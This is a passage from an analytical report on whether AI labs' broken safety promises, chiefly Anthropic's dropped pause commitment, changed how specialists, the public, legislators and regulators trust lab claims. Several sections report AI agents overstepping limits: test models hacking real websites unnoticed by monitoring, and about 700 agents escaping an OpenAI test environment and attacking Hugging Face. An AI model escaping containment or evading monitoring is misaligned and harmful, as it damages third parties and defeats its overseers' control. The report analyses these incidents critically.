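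It is much less clear whether Anthropic made the first promise. Its defenders say it didn't. Habryka accepts that most of the evidence is private and looks ambiguous to outsiders. Mowshowitz had the same impression as Bloom, and argues that Anthropic must have known how many people believed this and were basing career decisions on it, but didn't correct them.

Anthropic may have broken an implicit commitment to stay behind the frontier, of the kind Katherine Hawley includes in her account of trustworthiness, but on the available evidence it did not reverse a public position. The issue seems to have mattered a good deal to the people involved. Thomas thinks talk of staying behind the frontier did more to attract safety-minded recruits than the scaling policy did.

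Bloom reasonably treats the two episodes as a pattern, but they are not entirely independent evidence, because competition explains both. He had predicted years earlier that competition would weaken such commitments. Someone who shared that view in 2022 would already have put little trust in the pause commitment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of the labs, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the "tiniest credence" in the policy. His distrust of Anthropic in 2026 is therefore not evidence that the reversal lowered anyone's belief. He also wrote that, as far as he could recall, AI companies had gone back on every promise to do something expensive for safety when the time came to do it, with one partial exception. He left out at least one case, in May 2025, when Anthropic switched on the stricter safeguards its policy required even though it wasn't certain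 that its new model had crossed the threshold.

### Better to break a promise openly?

Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the commitment simply because it had promised to. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it. He would like Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, but not because of a promise he thinks it should never have made. He still thinks people should hold the company accountable for breaking the promise.

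Mowshowitz takes a similar position in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He believes Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for labs and governments to trust each other's promises. But he thanks the company for admitting it in advance: "Officially breaking the commitments now is higher integrity than silently breaking them later." He would no longer accept the word "commitment" from Anthropic for anything it could rewrite, and suggests "intending" instead.

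Anthropic was not always as open about the change as this praise implies. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said he didn't think the company was making "any kind of U-turn", but Karnofsky calls the move away from unilateral commitments the biggest change in the new version.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because they thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models that posed unacceptable risks. They came to view it more positively as they studied it. Anthropic, they reason, had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the exception for careless competitors, which would give it a reason to argue that it was adding little risk even if it was adding a lot. The third option, which they prefer, was to drop the promise, say why, and offer something else.

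AI safety specialists were less worried than others, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and knew the commitment had an exception. Yudkowsky had also put little faith in the promise, but he judged Anthropic much more harshly. The specialists still criticize Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was binding. They also point out that the company still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, and they fear that other labs will drop similar commitments without publishing reports like Anthropic's new ones.

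Other specialists cared more about what the decision implied about the state of the field. Chris Painter of METR took it as a sign that methods for measuring and reducing risk were falling behind the models, and therefore that society was unprepared. David Dalrymple, a researcher known online as davidad, argued that voluntary slowdowns had made sense in 2024, when they might have led to an international agreement, but that racing was now the safer choice. Both took Anthropic's explanation more or less at face value.

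### Did specialists also stop believing the findings?

One reader commented under Mowshowitz's post that they had "given up entirely" on taking Anthropic's corporate output at face value, because the episode had shown them how bad they were at judging whom to trust. The reader was also distressed that specialists were criticizing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more harshly than they criticized OpenAI, which the reader thought had hardly taken safety seriously at all. A lab that noticed this might well conclude that making no promises is safer.

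No one can say how common that reaction was. Mowshowitz quotes about 20 people, several of them Anthropic employees. Many know one another, and some had argued about this policy for years. People who felt personally misled had more reason to write about the news than people who didn't much care, and they had also relied on the promise more than a typical researcher or official would have.

Mowshowitz's views are the easiest to follow over time because he reviewed both the new policy and the reports published under it. He had been sceptical about the risk reports, but in August 2026 he wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), "It turns out I was wrong." Anthropic was disclosing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have withheld. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as the ones it reported, but hadn't expected the company to reveal them all. His view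 of Anthropic improved moderately, on the assumption that it wasn't leaving out the worst.

He writes that he now takes such documents "seriously" but not "literally". If a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, he expects the lab would rewrite the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects a lab would treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically had not. So he puts little weight on the exact rules but still gives Anthropic and OpenAI credit for their recent decisions about which models to release.

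He then assesses the report's argument that the risk from misalignment is low. He accepts that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour across most situations would probably have come to light. Without the report's evidence, he wouldn't have believed that Anthropic was likely to catch and limit other kinds of misalignment, and he still finds some of the supporting arguments weak. He rejects outright the claim that the report's list of eight routes to catastrophe is complete enough, arguing that ruling out those eight does little to rule out dangers the company didn't think of.

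Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's record the most weight where it bears directly on the claim being made. Anthropic argued that its monitoring would catch a seriously misbehaving model. Mowshowitz replies that in one set of tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, yet the company didn't notice until trouble at OpenAI prompted it to look back. That failure is much better evidence about Anthropic's monitoring than the broken pause commitment is.

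Criticism of this sort began before Anthropic changed its policy. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the labs' safety practices, published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He argued that labs reported results from dangerous-capability tests but usually didn't explain why those results, which often looked strong, meant that a model was safe. That objection would apply equally to a lab that had kept every promise, and only better evidence or a better argument can answer it.

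Anthropic later conceded part of the point when it announced version 3.0. It said its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer use those tests to argue strongly that a model's risk was low. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

These reactions suggest that specialists discounted Anthropic's promises far more than its findings. Mowshowitz almost entirely stopped relying on the promises but became more willing to learn from the reports. Williams and Freund welcomed the reports but warned that these still depended heavily on the company's own account. METR staff, who had access to unpublished material, supported some of the August report's conclusions and disputed others. But nobody asked these specialists before and after February how likely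 they thought a particular finding was to be true, so a modest loss of belief in the findings could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Has Anthropic kept its new promises?

Williams and Freund wrote that Anthropic's chance of regaining trust depended on whether it followed the new policy. By December 2026 its record was mostly good, although the new promises were easier to keep. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October the company finished building an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched everyone in its bug bounty programme combined, nearly three months ahead of schedule. Anthropic chose this goal partly because it looked achievable, and judged for itself whether it had succeeded, so meeting it is fairly weak evidence that the company would keep a promise that threatened its business.

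Anthropic has strengthened some of the checks on itself and loosened at least one. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, the power to request external reviews of its risk reports. In July it cut the number of employees entitled to see the unredacted reports. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to see them, and Anthropic had pointed out that those employees could object if the public version left out too much. Version 3.4 guarantees access to only 200 employees, while the rest see a minimally redacted copy. Anthropic announced the change and explained that some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

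Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Chief executive Dario Amodei announced the decision in an essay on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that the size of AI's risks depends on choices such as whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

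In April, Mowshowitz had predicted that Anthropic would keep releasing models almost regardless of its safeguards. He promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if it ever paused for an extended period in a way that significantly hurt the company. The November pause counts somewhat against his prediction, but by 5 December it was less than a week old, and it was unclear how much it had hurt Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news, though investors may have been reacting to what the pause implied about the model's power.

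Criticism continued after the announcement. Two days later, Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei had asserted, rather than argued, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their jobs. Anthropic also did not restore its old commitment. On 2 December it still listed version 3.4 as its current policy. Under that version, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" if that would make its models safer, so it could end the pause whenever it chose without breaking a promise.

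## Has the public lost trust in AI labs because of their reversals?

Americans widely distrust the people in charge of AI companies, but the polls give little reason to think that broken promises are the cause. AI safety specialists argued about Anthropic's pause commitment because they had read it, but most Americans don't know who runs the company.

### What pollsters asked about the companies

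Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of American adults released on 30 September, asked the most direct question, which was how much people trust the leaders of AI companies. Little or no trust was the answer of 74%, with 29% saying not so much and 45% saying none at all. Another 21% said some, and 3% said a lot.

In the same poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. People can support such standards without thinking that the labs lie. Even if all of the 14% who didn't support the standards trusted AI leaders, about four in ten of those who trust the leaders must have supported them.

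In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, about 73% of adults were worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). Someone could have this worry and still believe everything a company says in a system card.

CBS News (2026) and the polling firm YouGov asked 2,064 adults on 13–15 May whether AI companies and developers "are trying to encourage AI's use to" do each of four things. Of those surveyed, 78% said yes to giving themselves more power and 78% to replacing human workers, but 71% also said yes to making scientific and medical advances.

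### Did trust fall after the reversals?

A pollster would have to ask the same question about labs before and after a reversal to link distrust to it. Quinnipiac's earlier AI poll, also called *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), surveyed 1,397 adults on 19–23 March, but the results included no question about AI leaders. There is therefore no earlier figure to compare with the 74%, which might have been just as high before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February.

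Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) has the nearest thing to a long series. Each year Gallup and Bentley University ask whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In 2026, 27% said "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025 but somewhat more than in 2023 and 2024. Trust rose between 2023 and 2025, even though OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team and had to drop its restrictive exit agreements in that time. But the question covers any business that uses AI, including banks and supermarkets, so many people may not have had labs in mind.

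Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is better timed, because 1,241 people answered the same questions in February–March and again in June–July. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell from 42% to 39%, a change small enough that it could be due to chance. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 12 points over the same months, so the survey could detect a real shift in opinion. However, Anthropic abandoned its commitment a week into the first round, so not all of that round came before the reversal. The repeated questions also weren't about trust in companies.

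Opinion of AI in general can also change within weeks, as Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found in a survey on 1–5 October.

| What people said | Pollster | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| Trust businesses to use AI responsibly | Gallup | 31% (2025), 27% (2026) |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | Quinnipiac University Poll | 56% (April 2025), 70% (March 2026) |
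| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | Quinnipiac University Poll | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 42% (February–March 2026), 39% (June–July 2026) |
| AI is having a negative impact on society | Reuters/Ipsos | 36% (August 2026), 39% (September 2026) |
| Unfavourable view of AI | Navigator Research | 51% (September 2026), 45% (October 2026) |

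Public opinion of AI soured most clearly between April 2025 and March 2026, when OpenAI restructured and Anthropic gave up its pause commitment. But over the same period, fear for jobs grew much more than the share of people who thought businesses weren't open enough about their use of AI. Quinnipiac found little change in that share, which was 76% in March. If the reversals had made people think companies were less candid, it should have risen too, though it was already high and the question was again about businesses in general.

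### How many people could have noticed?

A reversal can lower someone's trust only if they hear about it, and none of these pollsters reports how many people had. The best available clue is how many people know the companies. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) of 1,690 adults, conducted on 18–19 June, 90% had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% of Anthropic's Claude. Navigator Research found that 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with Sam Altman and 83% with Dario Amodei.

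A reversal could anger everyone who follows AI policy closely without showing up in a national poll. Suppose that one in ten of the people who know of Claude heard that Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment, and that a third of those stopped trusting AI leaders altogether. Both figures are guesses, and the second is probably too high. Trust in AI leaders would fall by only 1.7 points nationally. Quinnipiac's March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, and a change between two polls with that margin would have to be nearly five points to be distinguishable from chance.

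Low awareness also makes polls about individual executives hard to interpret. In August 2026, CNBC and Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, "Who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" About three in four said they didn't trust Amodei, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026).

Yet in Navigator's poll of all adults, only 6% had a favourable view of Amodei and 12% an unfavourable one. Young people may know him better than older adults do, but hardly well enough to explain the gap. Many of them probably chose "don't trust" without having heard of him, which is reasonable but isn't evidence that he lost trust they once had in him.

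The ranking doesn't follow the labs' records of reversals either. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 69% distrusted Altman, 70% Elon Musk and 71% Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Altman did slightly better than Amodei, although OpenAI has the longest list of documented reversals. The most distrusted of the nine executives was Alex Karp of Palantir, a data company, at 81%. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, with 35% trusting him.

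### Does one lab's failure lower trust in the others?

We can't tell from the polls whether one lab's reversal lowers trust in the others, because nobody asked about each lab before and after a rival's reversal. Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg got similar scores, which could be because distrust spread between companies or because young people dislike technology executives in general.

Bayes' rule can help estimate how far distrust should spread from one lab to others. In the earlier worked example, one broken promise lowered a listener's confidence that a lab was candid from 90% to 72%. Whether the listener should also trust rival labs less depends on how much the labs have in common. If one lab's candor is unrelated to another's, confidence in the rivals should stay at 90%.

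Now suppose the listener thinks there is an 80% chance that all labs are candid and a 20% chance that only half are, perhaps because competition has corrupted the rest. Confidence in each lab is still 90%. When one lab breaks a promise, the chance that only half are candid rises from 20% to 36%, and confidence in a rival that has broken none falls to 82%. If three labs each break a promise, confidence in a fourth falls to about 63%, even if it has kept all of its own.

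That calculation assumes the labs broke their promises independently. If they all gave way to the same competitive pressure, confidence in the fourth should fall less.

The listener in this example can at least tell the labs apart. Someone who knows only that "an AI company" broke its word can't limit the blame to that company. Distrust can even spread from one industry to another. In the experiment on food research, one participant said that Kellogg's involvement reminded them of tobacco companies.

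A lab that keeps a promise that is hard to keep may therefore get little public credit, because many people won't know which lab kept it. It also has a reason to resent its rivals' reversals, since it loses some trust when they break their promises.

### Other reasons to distrust AI companies

Fear for jobs is the explanation for distrust with the most support in the polls. In June 2026, 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). Gallup's results by age fit this explanation. Among adults under 30, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year, while the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%. This doesn't prove that fear for jobs caused the fall in trust, but someone who expects a company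 to help eliminate their job has a reason to distrust it whether or not it changed its safety policy.

Some of the distrust may have little to do with AI. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Americans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal information about health care fell from 26% to 16%, and the share with that much trust in federal information about inflation fell from 26% to 18%, according to AP-NORC (2026), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Since trust is also falling on subjects unrelated to AI, a decline in trust in AI companies isn't necessarily due to anything the companies did. Zuckerberg and Musk were also famous and controversial well before AI labs had safety frameworks they could weaken.

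Views of AI also differ by party. In an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Views of Musk are even more divided. In Navigator's poll, unfavourable views of him exceeded favourable ones by 20 points among all Americans, while favourable views led by 31 points among Republicans.

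Between September and October, Republicans' opinion of AI itself improved from 47% favourable and 48% unfavourable to 54% favourable and 39% unfavourable. President Trump hosted AI executives at a summit in that period, although 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it.

The security incidents of 2026 and the labs' own statements make the autumn polls even harder to interpret. Several AI leaders called for a slowdown in September, shortly before Quinnipiac published its 74% figure. People may have become more worried about the companies because they believed what those companies' leaders said.

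### Distrusting a leader is not disbelieving a claim

In the same Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. At least 47% must therefore both distrust AI leaders and share a fear that some of those leaders have expressed. So someone who distrusts the leaders may still agree with a lab that says its models are dangerous, though they may not have got that fear from the labs. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed about AI, brought up *The Terminator*.

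The CBS answers also show that people can think badly of a company's motives without thinking badly of everything it does. At least 49% of respondents thought AI companies were trying both to gain power and to advance science and medicine. A question about trust in "leaders" combines views on motives, honesty, competence and perhaps wealth, so we can't infer from an answer of "none at all" whether that person would believe a lab's report that its model failed to help novices make a virus.

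Trust can also be a poor guide to what people do. In March, 21% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, but 51% had used AI to research something they were curious about. People who use AI without trusting it may check its answers, or the answers may not matter much to them. People usually can't check a lab's risk assessment, so distrust might have more effect on whether they believe it, but a poll on trust alone can't show whether it does.

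### An experiment to separate them

A pollster could test this by randomly assigning each person in a national sample to read one of four short, true news items about AI companies. Everyone would then read the same safety claim from the same lab, such as that its newest model gives little useful help with biological weapons, and estimate the chance that the claim is true, from 0 to 100%.

One group would read neutral news about the lab, and another would read bad news that involved no broken promise, such as a plan to automate office jobs. A third group would read about a reversal by the lab, and a fourth about a reversal by a rival. If the lab's own reversal lowered belief in its safety claims more than the bad news did, the broken promise would have an effect beyond making people dislike the lab. If the rival's reversal lowered that belief compared with neutral news, that would be evidence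 of spillover, but the pollster would also need a group that read other bad news about the rival to be sure that the broken promise was responsible.

The pollster should ask about trust in technology companies before showing the news item, to see whether people who already distrusted them react differently. Afterwards, separate questions about the lab's honesty, competence and reliability would show what kind of doubt the reversal raised. If ratings of reliability fell but belief in the claim didn't, people would be judging the evidence for the claim separately from the broken promise. Repeating the experiment with a warning instead of a reassurance would show whether the effect depends on what the lab claims.

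The study needn't be expensive. If people's estimates typically vary by about 25 points around the average, 400 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference. Four groups would require 1,600 people, slightly fewer than Verasight surveyed in June.

The result would measure the effect on people who have just read about a reversal. To estimate how much the reversal has already damaged public belief, the pollster would also have to find out how many people had heard of it beforehand. If hearing of the reversal lowers belief by five points but only one person in 20 has heard of it, average belief across the country falls by a quarter of a point.

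## Have reversals changed what lawmakers and regulators accept from labs?

Lawmakers and regulators follow AI labs more closely than most voters do, and some can demand evidence when they doubt a lab's claims. Their clearest objection to a broken promise concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Google and other companies promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as government institutes had helped test them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card (Google's term for a system card). It published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that August calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and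 the public".

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. This answered one of the lawmakers' complaints, that Google wouldn't confirm whether the institute took part. The lawmakers still had the better case, because the public could already use the March version and Google was promoting it as better than its competitors' models. Google's partial excuse for the delay was that it had released that version as a preview and said in May that a detailed report would come with the final one.

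The letter's signatories asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their tests. They didn't want Google to decide for itself when it had to keep its promise. They found Gemini's model card thin, but didn't claim that it was false or that Gemini was dangerous. The letter had no legal force, and was published by PauseAI, a group that campaigns against the race to build more powerful AI.

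Other labs used the same freedom. Nolan notes that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief, and that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model".

### Turning promises into legal duties

Three American states have since made some of these promises compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

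Under SB 53, a lab can still reverse a commitment if it publishes the new framework and its reasons within 30 days, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause commitment. The law is stricter about unannounced changes and about labs that break a promise still in their framework. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, the state can now ask a court to decide what the framework required, instead of leaving that to the lab.

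New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and goes further, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

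The audits are the biggest change, because under the other two laws outsiders still mostly read a lab's own account of itself. The lab does now risk a penalty if that account is false. But if auditors mainly check whether a lab follows its own framework, the lab could pass by weakening the framework first.

It is hard to show that broken promises led to these laws. California's legislature noted in the opening findings of SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. It did not name any company or reversal, though Google's late model card would be a good example. The bill drew on a 2025 report by experts appointed by the governor. They recommended a "trust but verify" approach and used tobacco and oil companies as cautionary examples.

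When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it argued that without such a law, labs might face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Supporters of the bill were therefore worried about promises that labs might break in future, and they didn't need to show that any lab had already broken one. Five months after the endorsement, Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, partly because of competitive pressure. The legislatures of California and New York had both passed their bills in 2025, so Anthropic's reversal can't have been the reason for either.

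### How a safety statement becomes evidence

States can also punish misleading safety claims under consumer-protection laws that long predate AI. In Florida, a deceptive act is a statement, omission or practice "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each violation without proving that it lied, as long as the state shows that the company knew or should have known its conduct was deceptive. A company can therefore be liable for incompetence as well as dishonesty, although a careful listener would treat the two differently.

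A state can use a company's broken promise as evidence that something else the company said was misleading, even if the broken promise wasn't itself deceptive. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) does this. It began the first lawsuit by an American state against OpenAI, on 1 June 2026, and also names Sam Altman as a defendant.

Florida cites OpenAI's founding promise to work without needing a financial return, and its 20% pledge, alleging that the Superalignment team got only 1–2% of the company's computing power. It also alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google by a day, and cut months of safety testing to one week. Florida argues from this that OpenAI put profit ahead of safety, so its assurances about safety and testing were false.

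The claim about GPT-4o is by far the most relevant, because it concerns the testing of a product that people in Florida used. A promise from 2015 about financial returns is weak evidence of whether a chatbot was safe a decade later. Much of this part of the complaint comes from press reports, especially one *New Yorker* article. Florida asked for a temporary injunction in September, and Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists both the motion and the suit as undecided.

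On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts, using the same kind of law but relying mostly on different facts. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). "OpenAI is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans," said the state's attorney general, Brenna Bird. The alleged lie is that ChatGPT is safe, and the evidence against that claim is how the product behaves, so the states could win without mentioning any abandoned policy.

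OpenAI responded that it had built protections for teenagers that many competitors lack, and that "no system can be perfect", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). This defense could help in court if OpenAI told customers about the remaining risks. OpenAI also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, but that is a policy argument and doesn't bear on whether its statements misled anyone.

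California's suit, filed on 16 November, depends more on what OpenAI said about its own research. In July, about 700 AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had repeatedly assured the public that it monitored such tests and ran them in secure environments, while breaking its own internal policies. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

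*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had improved safety since the summer. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the charge that the earlier assurances were misleading. The evidence in this case bears directly on the disputed claim, as it did when Anthropic's monitoring missed attacks by its own models.

California is seeking binding orders, the return of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The size of the penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. A hundred would cost each defendant $250,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI, while a million, perhaps one for each misled customer, would cost each defendant $2.5 billion.

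The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on deceptive business practices, is at an earlier stage. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents, each more than 50 pages long. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the FTC asked about security incidents and safeguards and requested marketing materials. With these documents, its lawyers can compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew.

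The FTC also plans to make executives testify, according to Curi's source. Neither company responded when Axios asked in September about the investigation. Such demands come before any lawsuit and don't mean the FTC has found deception.

### Security incidents as a rival explanation

Officials did far more about AI labs in the second half of 2026 than before, and the simplest explanation is the security incidents that came to light from July. Anthropic's models had hacked outsiders during tests. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of possible incidents, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026).

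| Action in 2026 | Main complaint | Likely trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Florida sues OpenAI and Altman (1 June) | False assurances that ChatGPT is safe and well tested | Harm to users, with broken promises as evidence |
| FTC opens an investigation (summer) | Possible risks to consumers | Unclear |
| Alabama subpoenas OpenAI (August) | Possible deceptive practices | Hugging Face attack |
| Eight states sue OpenAI (14 October) | Harm to children and deception of adults | Mainly harm to users |
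| California sues OpenAI (16 November) | False assurances about how it tests models | Hugging Face attack |

Some of these actions were clearly responses to the incidents. Alabama opened its investigation over a data breach that *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) calls "massive." Fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, citing the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General).

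California offers a rough comparison between the effects of a reversal and those of an incident. In May, a coalition of more than 50 organizations asked the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to revisit the agreement that had let OpenAI restructure, arguing that the company had abandoned its charitable mission (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)). In September, he announced an investigation into the Hugging Face attack. The comparison is imperfect because the coalition was asking Bonta to reopen his own deal, which he had other reasons to resist.

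That agreement is also the best evidence that a reversal can change what a regulator accepts. Bonta's binding conditions included an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). But he could impose conditions because OpenAI was a charity and needed his approval. Neither Google nor Anthropic needed anyone's approval when Google deleted its pledge on weapons and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

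Some of the official action began too early for the July attack to explain it. Florida sued seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed, on 21 July, that its models were responsible. Walker reports that the FTC's investigation also began before that disclosure. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, instead describes it as the first major regulatory action to follow the reports of rogue AI. Both could be right if the FTC started with a different concern and widened its investigation later. The FTC hasn't explained why it opened the investigation. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, has accused AI companies of stirring up panic to get rules that would protect them from smaller competitors, so he doesn't simply share the safety advocates' worries.

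Meta's settlement with the states probably did more to prompt the eight states' suits than either cause did. In August, Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement of claims that its social networks harmed children. Nearly every state took part, so attorneys general had just seen consumer-protection law work against a technology company. The October suits do mention hacking, as the headline of Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) shows, but their main allegations concern what ChatGPT says to its users.

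On this evidence, reversals rarely prompted officials to act. They were more useful once officials had decided to act for another reason, because they helped to show what a company knew and prioritized. OpenAI's earlier assurances about its safeguards mattered in a similar way. California could have called the Hugging Face attack a public nuisance without them, but it needed them to accuse the company of misleading the public.

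### The White House accepts another pledge

While the states were going to court, President Trump accepted new promises from the same companies. On 29 September, a day before the FTC confirmed its investigation, he signed an accord with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, and the chief executives of Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to adopt "robust internal controls", to have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls worked, and to have a committee of each company's board review the results.

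Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*. The companies were already doing some of what it asks, or had promised to, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Four of the signatories have weakened or voided pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. The White House still asked for more voluntary promises, so the companies' record has not made it unwilling to accept them.

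But a government can accept a promise it doesn't much believe. Trump said on the same day that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI, and he described its development as a race with China. A voluntary accord is attractive to a president who doesn't want to regulate, even if the companies keep only half of it.

The accord differs from the commitments the White House secured in 2023 because the companies have now agreed that outsiders should check their controls. It also leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, still objected to putting "so much faith in self-policing" and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Amodei, who had just signed, said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

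The administration soon went beyond the accord. Early in October, after an incident involving Anthropic's use of government systems, a new federal task force announced that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix them, Curi writes. That incident, rather than a broken promise, prompted the White House to move from voluntary steps to a mandate.

### Does liability make labs truthful or quiet?

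If labs can be penalized for false safety claims, they have a reason to make fewer of them. In the earlier worked example, a safety claim from a lab that had broken one promise justified 73% belief that its model was safe. If the threat of penalties made strategic labs stay silent about half of their unsafe models instead of calling them all safe, the same claim would justify 82% belief.

Liability can also discourage honest labs from disclosing dangers, because anything they admit may later help prove that they knew. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes, and Florida quotes it as evidence that the company had known of this for years. California supports its argument that the July attack was foreseeable by pointing out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Lawyers for other labs may therefore advise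 their clients to disclose less in their system cards.

If candid labs in the example also kept quiet half the time, regardless of what they found, a safety claim would justify 78% confidence. That is still higher than 73%, but people would hear nothing about many models.

OpenAI's record since July somewhat supports the worry about silence. California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. The larger number came out because an attorney general had the power to demand it. Even then, California says, OpenAI mostly handed over public information, blog posts and redacted messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of "stonewalling".

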